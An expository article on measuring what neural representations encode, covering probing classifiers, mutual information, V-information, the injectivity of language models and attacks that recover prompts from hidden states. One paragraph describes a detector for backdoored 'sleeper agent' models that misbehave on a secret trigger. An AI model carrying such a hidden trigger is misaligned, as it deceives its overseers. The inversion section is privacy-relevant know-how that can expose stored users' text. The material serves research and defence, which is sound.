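# Measuring what a neural representation encodes: information-theoretic probes and their limits in high-dimensional embeddings

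## What it means to measure what a representation encodes

When a language model reads a sentence or an image classifier processes a photograph, each layer of the network takes in a list of numbers and computes a new one for the next layer. Such a list, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long, is a *representation*, or *embedding*, of the input. Training determines how the network computes the numbers, but nobody labels what each one means. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the field, Belinkov (2021) writes that a main motive for the early research was that people had vectors that worked but little idea what the vectors captured.

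Probing is a common way to measure what a representation encodes. A researcher picks an *attribute*, a property of the input such as a word's part of speech, a speaker's sex or the treatment a patient received, and trains a second model, the *probe*, to predict it from the representation alone. If the probe does well, people say that the representation "encodes" the attribute. They use the word to make several different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Below, Z is the representation and A is the attribute.

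### How a probe works

A test for tense illustrates the procedure. It is one of ten that Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built for sentence embeddings in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and used an automatic parser to label each main verb as past or present. They ran every sentence through a frozen encoder (one whose weights no longer changed) and stored the resulting vector with its label. They then trained a classifier on 100,000 examples to predict the label from the vector, used another 10,000 for validation, and computed the final score on a further 10,000. Half the sentences were past and half present, so guessing earns 50%. No target verb form occurred in more than one of the three sets, so the classifier could not succeed just by learning that "announced" is past.

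A probe predicted the tense of a sentence's main verb with 89.5% accuracy from the vectors of an encoder trained to translate English into French. A probe on averaged pretrained word vectors reached 89.1%. Conneau and colleagues explain that averaging does so well because, in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. The encoder's score therefore shows that a classifier can recover the tense from the vector, but not whether the encoder identified the main verb.

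Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on word embeddings. A year later, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to successive layers of image-recognition networks. Their probe computes softmax(Wz + b). It multiplies the layer's vector z by a matrix W of learned weights, adds a learned offset b, and rescales the results into probabilities that sum to one. Training the probe is a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global minimum. No training signal flows back from the probe into the network, and Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into classes, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block, with one tiny increase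 along the way.

(Prediction can also run the other way, from attributes to the vector, as neuroscientists do with brain recordings. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls that an encoding probe and the ordinary kind a decoding probe.)

Belinkov points out that a probing score depends on the probe and the labelled data as well as on the network and its training data. Changing the classifier changes the score, even though the vectors stay the same. It would be good to have a quantity that depends only on A and Z.

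### Entropy, loss and mutual information

Information theory supplies one. *Entropy* measures how uncertain A is before anyone has seen the vector:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible values a. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and an attribute with two equally likely values has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same attribute has an entropy of 0.693 nats.

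*Conditional entropy*, H(A|Z), is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the vector is known. The formula is the same with p(a|z) in place of p(a), averaged over the vectors z. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

I(A;Z) = H(A) − H(A|Z)

The mutual information between A and Z is zero when they are independent and reaches H(A) when Z determines A. These definitions depend on the true probability p(a|z), not on any probe, and p(a|z) is unknown for a vector of a thousand numbers. Some methods estimate mutual information without training a classifier on labels, but high dimensions cause problems for them too. A probe uses its own probability q(a|z) in place of p(a|z).

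Using the wrong probabilities has a price, and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* gives its size:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]

Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, illustrates divergence with a deck of cards. You believe the four suits are equally likely, but someone has removed all the black cards. The divergence between the true deck and your belief is log 4 − log 2, which is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) explains divergence in terms of codes. A code designed for four equally likely suits uses 2 bits per card, but the red deck needs only 1. The 2 bits used are the *cross-entropy*, the 1 bit needed is the entropy, and the 1 bit wasted is the divergence.

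The waste is never negative, a fact known as Gibbs' inequality. Because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, −D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) ≤ 0, where the sums run over the values with p > 0.

Now apply this to a probe. Its *log loss* on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct value, and its cross-entropy is the average of that loss. Splitting the cross-entropy as with the cards gives

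cross-entropy of the probe = H(A|Z) + average divergence between p(·|z) and q(·|z)

The last term is at least zero, so the probe's loss never falls below the true conditional entropy. Subtract both sides from H(A) and the result is a lower bound:

I(A;Z) ≥ H(A) − cross-entropy of the probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) derives this bound and treats estimating mutual information as the purpose of probing. For that purpose, the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, however complicated it is, because it gives the tightest bound. This conclusion surprised many in the field, where simple probes were popular.

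Here is the arithmetic for the simplest case. Let A have two equally likely values, so that H(A) = 1 bit. Let the probe give 90% to one value and 10% to the other on every vector, and let it be right 90% of the time. Such a probe is *calibrated*: its stated confidence matches its success rate. When it is right it loses −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits, and when it is wrong it loses −log₂ 0.1 = 3.322 bits. The average is

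0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the vector carries at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the attribute.

The vector may carry more information than this lower bound. Suppose the probe is wrong on exactly those vectors whose last entry is negative. A better probe could flip its answer on those vectors and make no mistakes, which would show that the vector carried the full bit. The bound can also be loose because the probe is overconfident. If a probe is right on the same 90% of cases but always assigns 99% probability to its answer, its loss is 0.68 bits and the bound falls to 0.32, even though the vector is unchanged. The missing 0.21 bits are entirely divergence, and lowering the probe's confidence would recover them.

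Log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, but Chodrow gives a theorem as the reason to use it. Up to rescaling and adding a constant, log loss is the only loss for which a forecaster does best by reporting the true probabilities and the penalty depends only on the probability given to what actually happened.

The cross-entropy comes from a finite test set, so the bound is an estimate. For the calibrated probe above, 10,000 test vectors give a standard error of about 0.01 bits. H(A) is also seldom exactly 1 bit. Pimentel and colleagues used 16 English part-of-speech tags of unequal frequency, which have an entropy of 3.61 bits. Their best probe on the word vectors of multilingual BERT, a widely used language model, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so by the same subtraction those vectors carry roughly 3.38 of the 3.61 bits.

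### What a layer can do to information

Each layer of a network is a computation on the layer before it. The *data-processing inequality* says that no computation g on Z can raise its mutual information with A:

I(A;Z) ≥ I(A;g(Z))

The reason is short: anyone who holds Z can compute g(Z) for themselves, so g(Z) cannot offer anything that Z lacks.

An *injective* map sends different inputs to different outputs, so one can in principle undo it. Such a map leaves mutual information unchanged. Neither the map nor its inverse can add information, and applying both recovers the original variable, so neither can have removed any. For smooth injective maps between continuous variables, *Estimating Mutual Information* derives the same result from the formula for mutual information in an appendix. The map rescales the joint density and the product of the marginal densities by the same factors, which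 cancel in the ratio.

The inequality applies when Z is everything a layer computes, taken together, but not when Z is the vector for a single word. In a language model, each word's vector takes in information from neighbouring words, so it can gain information from one layer to the next even though the layer as a whole cannot. For example, the vector for "love" can gain information about whether the word is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence.

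No later layer can hold more information about the photograph's class than the pixels do, yet in the ResNet-50 result the probe's error dropped from 99% to 31% from the lower layers to the higher ones. Alain and Bengio explain this with a picture of a lion on the savannah, printed next to the raw bytes of a file in hexadecimal. The bytes contain more information, but only the picture could warn you of the lion in time to save your life. Deeper layers lose information, or at best keep it, while putting what is left into a form that a linear classifier can use.

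### Four questions behind one word

So "the representation encodes A" may be a claim about mutual information or a claim about convenience, and people use it for at least two more things besides. It helps to ask separately whether the attribute is present, whether a given reader can extract it, whether the network uses it, and whether anyone can show that it is absent. ("Reader" here means any procedure that takes the vector and returns a guess about A.)

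Presence means only that I(A;Z) is above zero. This condition is easy to meet because so many things correlate with one another. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the kind of ink its printer had in stock. For a state to count as a representation in the sense that interests cognitive science, Yetman also requires that the system can exploit the information, that exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and that the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. A probe that reliably beats guessing on fresh data establishes presence, but does not by itself establish any of these further conditions.

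How much information can be extracted from a representation depends on the reader. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in cipher, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plan but is useless to anyone who cannot break the cipher. Trained networks show something similar. Conneau and colleagues also tested whether a probe could tell which one of 1,000 given words a sentence contained. For one encoder design, the probe succeeded 88.8% of the time when the weights were random and untrained, but only 17.5% of the time after the encoder was trained to reproduce its input sentence, a task that would seem to require the words. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the words may still be stored in some complex way that their probe could not easily read. This is a reasonable guess, but the accuracy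 figure cannot confirm it. A measure called V-information includes this dependence on the reader in its definition by fixing in advance which models the reader may use.

Whether the network uses the attribute is a causal question, and a probe does not affect the network's output. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks on data where every example had the same value of some attribute, so the attribute was no help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the representations, so a representation can encode information that the network does not need for its task.

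The opposite mismatch appears in *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well a language model interprets sensor readings from industrial machines. A linear probe on the model's internal vectors detected whether a fault was present with 83% accuracy. The model's own answers were far less accurate and leaned towards reporting a fault. The model may not use the fault information in its vectors, or it may use that information but have a badly set threshold for reporting a fault. To tell which, one has to intervene by changing the vector and checking whether the answer changes.

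For some purposes, such as detection, it is enough that information is present in a representation and can be extracted, whether or not the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, discusses a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they meet a secret trigger. The detector takes the average difference between the model's vectors for two sets of contrasting prompts, such as a yes and a no to "Are you doing something dangerous?", and scores new inputs along that direction. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking.

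A probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, so a failed probe does not show that the information is absent. Its bound is zero, which was already known because mutual information is never negative. A probe can fail completely even when the vector determines the property. For example, let two entries of Z each be +1 or −1 by separate flips of a fair coin, and let A be "yes" exactly when they agree. The two entries together determine A, so the vector carries a full bit about it. Yet the linear probe with the lowest log loss gives "yes" a probability of one half every time, so its loss is 1 bit and its bound is zero.

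Early papers were often less careful. Belinkov quotes one that took low accuracy to mean that the information was not represented, and another that did the same but added in brackets that perhaps it was just not encoded in a useful way. Barez and colleagues now count it as an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from a probe's poor performance that an attribute is missing. A hospital that wants to share patient embeddings without revealing who received which treatment needs instead an upper bound on what any reader could recover, including readers that nobody has built yet. Such a bound is called a *certificate* if it holds with a stated probability given the samples.

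## Mutual information and why it fails to distinguish representations

If the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, the best probe is the one with the lowest loss. Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that, under an assumption they called mild, the vectors a language model computes for a sentence carry exactly as much information about any attribute as the sentence itself. If so, mutual information cannot show that one model represents grammar better than another, because the value would be the same for every model.

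### The best probe has the lowest loss

A probe's lower bound on I(A;Z) falls short of the true value by the average divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's:

I(A;Z) = H(A) − cross-entropy + E[D(p‖q)]

where E stands for the average over vectors. The last term is the gap between the bound and the truth.

For a given A and Z, only the cross-entropy and the gap depend on the probe, so a probe whose cross-entropy is 0.1 bits lower has a gap 0.1 bits smaller, whatever the probe's size. A very large probe may overfit its training examples, but that raises its loss on held-out data, so we would reject it when comparing probes.

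Many researchers had preferred small probes because a large one might learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues call this distinction between decoding a representation and learning the task a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict A from Z only to the extent that Z carries information about A. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the dichotomy is valid. Solving the formula for the cross-entropy shows that a low value can come from high mutual information or from a small gap. Both arguments are partly right. When probes are compared on a single representation, only the gap can vary, so the lowest loss gives the best estimate. When two representations are compared, the mutual information can vary too, and a lower loss does not show which term is responsible.

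### Control functions and the gain

A probe on BERT's vectors recovers about 3.38 of the 3.61 bits of English part-of-speech information, but this number means little without a baseline. Most English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a dictionary would also do well. Pimentel and colleagues therefore compare Z with c(Z), where the *control function* c deliberately throws something away. (The better-known control tasks randomize the labels instead.) By the data-processing inequality, c(Z) cannot carry more information than Z. They call the difference the *gain*:

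G = I(A;Z) − I(A;c(Z)) = H(A|c(Z)) − H(A|Z)

The gain equals a conditional mutual information, I(A;Z|c(Z)), which is what Z adds for someone who already knows c(Z). By definition,

I(A;Z|c(Z)) = H(A|c(Z)) − H(A|Z,c(Z))

Z determines c(Z), so knowing both is the same as knowing Z. The last term is therefore H(A|Z), and the right side equals G.

Their control functions recover the word from its vector, then look up a vector that is the same for that word in every sentence. One lookup table contained pretrained fastText vectors. The other, called one-hot, gave each word a random vector that was then adjusted during training. With both tables, the gain measures how much information the surrounding sentence adds beyond the word's identity.

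### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues used multilingual BERT and grammatically annotated sentences in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural probes with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and measured its loss on test data. The probes predicted either a word's part of speech or its dependency label, which is its grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object. Probes for dependency labels received the vectors of both words.

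For English part of speech, fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.23, so the estimated gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. The table gives the results for all eleven languages in bits. Because of rounding, some gains differ by 0.01 from the difference between the two losses.

| Language | Training words | H(A), part of speech | Loss, BERT | Loss, fastText | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency label |
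|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
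| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

BERT beat fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages, and its largest gain, in Korean, was less than 9% of the total entropy. Dependency labels rely more on context, and BERT did better on them in all eleven languages, by between 1.2% (Turkish) and 12.2% (English).

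Six of the part-of-speech gains are negative, although the data-processing inequality says that a gain cannot be. The inequality is about true mutual information, while the table reports differences between the losses of two probes. Each loss includes its own gap, so

true gain = estimated gain + gap of the BERT probe − gap of the control probe

The true gain in Turkish is at least zero, but the estimate is −0.13. Sampling error aside, the BERT probe's gap must therefore be at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. But the amount of data does not fully explain the results, since Finnish has over 160,000 training words and a negative gain, while Marathi has the fewest and a positive gain, though measured on only 412 test words.

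The same formula shows that an estimated gain can be too high, since a difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound in either direction. Against the one-hot control, BERT's estimated gain in Turkish was 0.52 bits. The fastText probe, which also received only the word as input, had a loss of 0.23 bits. The word therefore leaves at most about 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and the sentence cannot add more information than that. Most of the 0.52 bits must be the one-hot probe's gap, because its predictions for words missing from its training set were only guesses.

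### Why an injective encoder loses nothing

Let S be a sentence and let f be the encoder, so that f(S) is the full list of vectors it computes. The theorem of Pimentel and colleagues takes one line:

I(A;S) ≥ I(A;f(S)) ≥ I(A;f⁻¹(f(S))) = I(A;S)

This is the earlier argument about injective maps, applied to a whole encoder, so what remains is to check its premises.

The first inequality requires that the vectors depend on the sentence and on nothing else that varies with A. A frozen network with no randomness satisfies this. BERT's training on a huge amount of text adds no information about A, because that training is stored in the weights, which are the same for every sentence, and a constant has no mutual information with anything.

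The second inequality requires f to be injective so that f⁻¹ exists. Pimentel and colleagues assume something stronger, that no two word vectors from different sentences or positions ever coincide, so that a single word's vector identifies its whole sentence. They argue that a coincidence is infinitely unlikely because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. This shows that every sentence could have its own vector, but not that a particular network assigns vectors that way. A network that mapped every sentence to zero would have the same number of possible vectors available.

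Mutual information also assumes that the reader knows the true distribution p(a|z). Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, instead use a reader that starts from a prior belief and learns from a set of examples, and they measure how much the vector lowers that reader's loss. This quantity can be negative. Suppose A and Z are independent fair coin flips, but the reader starts out believing that they agree two times out of three. The reader's loss is 1 bit without Z and 1.085 bits with it. Processing the vector can also increase the quantity, because a better-arranged vector takes fewer examples to learn from. With unlimited data and a model that includes the true distribution, the quantity converges to ordinary mutual information, and the earlier result holds again.

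If the premises hold, then for any two injective encoders of the same text, H(A) and I(A;Z) are identical, and the formula for the gap leaves

difference in best probe loss = difference in gap

So when a researcher reports that one model's vectors beat another's by 0.2 bits, the mutual-information view counts the entire difference as estimation error. That difference may well be what the researcher cares about. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the field study ease of extraction instead. With perfect probes, even their own gain measure would equal I(A;S|W), where W is the word. This quantity reflects how much context matters in a language and is the same for every model.

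### Language models keep different prompts apart

A *decoder-only* language model, the design behind GPT and Llama, reads from left to right. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens (words or pieces of words) up to that position, so only the last token's vector can reflect the entire prompt. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, the map from prompts to last-token vectors is injective, meaning that no two prompts share the same vector.

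The assumptions are a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and at least one attention head in each block (attention lets a position use information from earlier ones). Every component must be *real-analytic*, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must use finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1.

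The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve has no area. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ in the last token, the weights can pass that token's embedding straight through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first token that differs. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the weights that give any two prompts the same vector still form a set with no volume, and random initial weights avoid it with probability one. This remains true after training, because the weights that a gradient step would move into a set with no volume themselves form a set with no volume.

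The theorem also applies to untrained networks. A language model with random weights carries as much information about the grammar of its prompt as the same model does after training, so mutual information does not measure what training achieved.

The proof does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions, so uniqueness is still an assumption for the model in the eleven-language study. According to von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, networks with ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, also fall just outside the formal argument, as does training that clips gradients or rounds its updates. It is also possible to build a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from internal vectors to a model's output probabilities.

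Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and code through six models and found no collisions among the roughly 5 billion pairs of prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last, where a distance below 0.000001 would have counted as a collision. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among 343 billion pairs. These tests support the theorem, but they cover a tiny sample of all possible prompts and so can't replace its proof.

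### Recovering the prompt

The inverse is practical to compute, at least for someone who has the model's weights and the vectors at every position of one layer. The SIPIT algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues recovers the prompt one token at a time. Given the tokens found so far, it runs the model on candidates for the next one until the resulting vector matches the observed one, which happens only for the right token. In the worst case it tries the entire vocabulary at each position, but it uses gradients to try likely candidates first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

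In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different attack on the same small model. Their method adjusts an artificial token embedding by gradient descent until the model's vector matches the observed one, then looks for the nearest real tokens. With up to 600 steps and 100 candidates per position, it recovered 35% of 10-token web prompts exactly. This rose to 66.9% with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, and to 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. On a shared set of 100 prompts, the last two settings recovered 73% and 96%, while SIPIT recovered all 100 and was at least 27 times faster.

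In every run, the vectors came from the same model and uniquely identified the prompt. The recovery rate rose from 35% to 97.5% because the search became more thorough. The most common failures were "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie in a crowded region where a small error leads to the wrong neighbour. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover, which is a privacy risk for anyone who stores such vectors believing they are anonymous.

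### Rounding, pooling and noise

The theorem assumes real numbers, but computers round them to finite precision. *GILBO* (2018) estimates that one floating-point number can carry about 26 bits of information, and a 16-bit number cannot carry more than 16. The last-token vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying an arbitrary token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so the vector can specify at most roughly 3,900 arbitrary tokens. The model accepts prompts of over 100,000 tokens, so some prompts must share a vector, and strict injectivity fails in practice. But nearly all of those prompts are random strings that nobody will ever type. Mutual information weights prompts by how often they occur, so these collisions hardly affect it.

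Coarser rounding has a visible effect. von Strauss stored the vectors of an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and rounded every entry to 8 or 4 bits. There were no collisions at 8 bits and 1,713 colliding pairs at 4, mostly in the deeper layers. A simple condition guarantees safety. Rounding with step size δ moves each entry by at most δ/2, and so moves a vector with d entries by at most √d·δ/2. Two vectors at distance m cannot meet if √d·δ < m. For this model √d is 64, so the step must be less than 1/64 of the smallest distance between any two vectors. (Rounding the weights is another matter: Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights.)

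Identifying one of 100,000 equally likely prompts takes 16.6 bits, and 1,713 colliding pairs would remove at most 0.03 bits. So although rounding can break the theorem, mutual information is still not a useful way to rank encoders.

Pooling, which combines the vectors of several tokens into one, can lose much more. If each word has a fixed vector, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average, so the average doesn't show who bit whom. It is less clear whether averaging contextual vectors loses information. The average is a smooth function of the weights, so the analytic argument would probably carry over, but the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues is about the last token. The eleven-language study averaged the vectors of word pieces, so it relied on averages being unique too.

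Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) observe in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the mutual information between input and layer is useless as a measurement in a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions. It is infinite for continuous inputs, and for discrete inputs it equals the input's entropy, H(S), for all weights outside a set of measure zero. When they add Gaussian noise to each unit, the mutual information becomes finite and depends on the geometry of the representation. It is then roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable despite the noise.

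Suppose one encoder maps four equally likely inputs to 0, 1, 2 and 3, and another maps them to 0, 0.001, 2 and 2.001. Both encodings carry 2 bits about the input. With added noise of standard deviation 0.1, the first still carries almost 2 bits, but the second carries about 1, because the noise makes the two points in each close pair nearly impossible to tell apart.

Noise therefore makes it possible to distinguish encoders by mutual information, but the result depends on how large the noise is relative to the encoder's outputs. Multiplying the second encoder's outputs by 10,000 makes the same noise irrelevant, although it changes only the encoder's units. *DeepInvert* (2026) reports on a privacy defence that adds noise with an average size of 0.056 to any model's vectors. The average entry is 0.366 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.084 in Qwen3.5-27B, so the signal is about 6.5 times the noise in the first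 model and 1.5 times in the second, and attacks on the second work less well.

The shape of the noise also matters. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested noise confined to 128 directions of Mistral-7B's vectors. An attacker who matched noisy vectors to candidate prompts by ordinary distance was right 7% of the time, while one who knew the shape of the noise and discounted those directions was right every time. Noise scaled to each entry's effect on the model's output did better, cutting the share of GPT-2 prompts recovered by a trained inverter from 94% to 0%. But it also made the vectors less useful, and none of the 1,536 noise designs Bell tried kept both moderate usefulness and moderate privacy.

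### What mutual information can still compare

Mutual information still distinguishes representations that had access to different inputs. The gain, for example, compares the word alone with the word in its sentence. Similarly, a decoder-only model's vector for "love" in "love is blind" depends on nothing after "love", while BERT's can also reflect "is blind", so BERT's may carry more information about the part of speech. This difference would remain even with a perfect probe. Mutual information can also compare attributes within one representation, though with an injective encoder the result describes the text and not the encoder.

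Mutual information is also the right quantity when someone discards information on purpose. If a hospital releases patient embeddings after heavy rounding, pooling or added noise, I(A;Z) measures how much information about the treatment remains available to the best possible reader. If the hospital releases unaltered vectors from an injective encoder, it needs no probe, because the vectors contain all the information about the treatment that the patient's record does.

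## Information available to a limited reader

Under the mutual-information view, when a probe does better on one injective encoder than on another, the whole difference is due to the probe. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead include the reader's limits in the definition of information. Their quantity, *V-information*, measures how much a vector helps the best reader in a fixed set predict the target.

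### Predictive families and V-information

The *predictive family*, V, is the set of models the reader may use. It might contain all linear probes, or all neural networks of a certain shape. Each model f takes a vector z and returns f[z], a probability for every value of the attribute. It must also return probabilities, f[∅], when it gets no vector.

The *V-entropy* of A is the lowest average log loss that models in V can reach without the vector, and the *conditional V-entropy* is the lowest they can reach with it:

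H_V(A) = inf E[−log f[∅](A)]

H_V(A|Z) = inf E[−log f[Z](A)]

Here inf, the infimum over all f in V, is the value that the losses can approach as closely as you like, even if no single model reaches it. V-information is the difference:

I_V(Z→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|Z)

The notation includes an arrow because usable information depends on direction. For example, cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. If h is such a function and V contains all fast programs, then X provides a lot of usable information about h(X), but h(X) provides very little about X.

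Xu and colleagues place one condition on V, which they call *optional ignorance*. If some model in V ever outputs a prediction P, then V must also contain a model that outputs P every time, with or without a vector. Under this condition, they prove that V-information is never negative, and that it is zero when A and Z are independent. Without the condition, V-information can be negative. Suppose V contains a single model and A has two equally likely values. The model gives each value 50% when it has no vector, but when it has one, it gives 90% to one value or the other, depending on the sign of the vector's first entry. If that entry is unrelated to A, seeing the vector raises the loss from 1 bit to 1.74, so the V-information is −0.74 bits. Optional ignorance requires V to include a model that always answers 50%, which brings the V-information back to zero. Linear probes meet the condition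 because their weights can be set to zero while the offset is kept.

The offset of an ordinary softmax probe can match any label frequencies, so H_V(A) equals H(A) for such probes. V-information is then the tightest lower bound on I(A;Z) that probes in V can give, and enlarging V can raise this bound but not lower it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) uses V-information as a lower bound, with linear probes. The mutual-information view treated the gap between a probe's bound and I(A;Z) as an error, but that gap is now part of what the researcher wants to measure.

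### Two special cases

If V contains every possible function, one of them outputs the true p(a|z) and so has zero divergence from it. The conditional V-entropy then equals H(A|Z), and V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

Now let A be a number, such as a patient's age, and let each model in V predict a bell curve whose centre is a linear function φ(z) and whose variance is always ½. The density of this curve is exp(−(a − φ(z))²)/√π, so the log loss in nats is the squared error plus a constant. Without the vector, the best centre is the mean age, and the average squared error is the variance. The constants cancel:

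I_V(Z→A) = Var(A) − lowest mean squared error = Var(A) × R²

R² is the share of the variance that a linear regression explains, a standard statistic that researchers used long before anyone defined V-information.

If ages in years have a variance of 100 and the regression explains 60% of it, the V-information is 60 nats. Measuring age in decades reduces it to 0.6 nats, though mutual information does not depend on units. If age and the vector are jointly Gaussian, their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − 0.6), or 0.46 nats. V-information can therefore exceed mutual information when the models in V fit the attribute badly even without a vector. Here, they fit a bell curve of variance ½ to ages with a variance of 100. The lower bound holds for softmax probes, but not for every family.

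### How computation creates usable information

Xu and colleagues consider an intercepted message encrypted with RSA, a widely used method, when the public key is known. With unlimited computation, a reader could work out the decrypted message from the encrypted one and vice versa, so both have the same mutual information with anything the reader might want to predict. But if V is a class of language-processing models, those models can use a lot of the information in the decrypted message and almost none in the encrypted one. Decryption therefore increases V-information, whereas no computation can increase mutual information, by the data-processing inequality.

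The proof of that inequality relied on anyone who holds Z being able to compute g(Z), which a limited reader may not be able to do. The inequality still holds for any g that the reader can compute first, meaning that whenever f is in V, so is the model that computes g and then applies f. A linear probe can absorb any linear map into its weights, so a nonlinear layer can add linearly usable information but a purely linear one can't. *Conditional probing* (2021) treats a language model as something like the decryption step, in that it constructs V-information about grammar from raw text.

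Xu and colleagues compared mutual information with V-information on 20-frame videos of two moving handwritten digits. In one version the motion was deterministic, so mutual information was the same for every pair of frames and could not be used to identify neighbouring frames. With an image-generating network as V, the V-information between frames was enough to recover their order, provided the frames were fewer than nine steps apart.

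### The exclusive-or example

Everything can be calculated exactly for the two coin flips, the earlier example on which the linear probe failed. If the entries are z₁ and z₂, the attribute A (whether they agree) is their product, which is the exclusive-or function in another notation. The last column of the table gives each vector in new coordinates.

| z₁ | z₂ | A = z₁z₂ | New vector (z₁, z₁z₂) |
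|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | (+1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | (−1, +1) |

The mutual information is 1 bit, as before, but the linear V-information is zero, by a short argument from *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing attributes from representations. A linear probe computes scores from the vector, and log loss is a convex function of those scores. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over the vectors with a given value of A is at least the loss at their average score. Because the probe is linear, their average score is the score of their average vector. That vector is (0, 0) both for A = +1, where the vectors are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and for A = −1. So a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess, which has a loss of at least 1 bit.

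*LEACE* also proves the converse, that if no linear probe beats the best constant guess on log loss, then the average vector is the same for every value of the attribute. Linear V-information is therefore zero exactly when these averages are equal.

Replacing the vector with (z₁, z₁z₂) leaves the mutual information at 1 bit, because multiplying the two entries recovers z₂. The second entry is now the attribute itself, so a linear probe with weight w on that entry can assign the correct value a probability of 1/(1 + e^−w), for a loss of log₂(1 + e^−w) bits. The loss is 0.01 bits at w = 5 and approaches zero as w grows, but it never reaches zero at a finite weight, which is why the definition needs an infimum. The linear V-information is therefore 1 bit.

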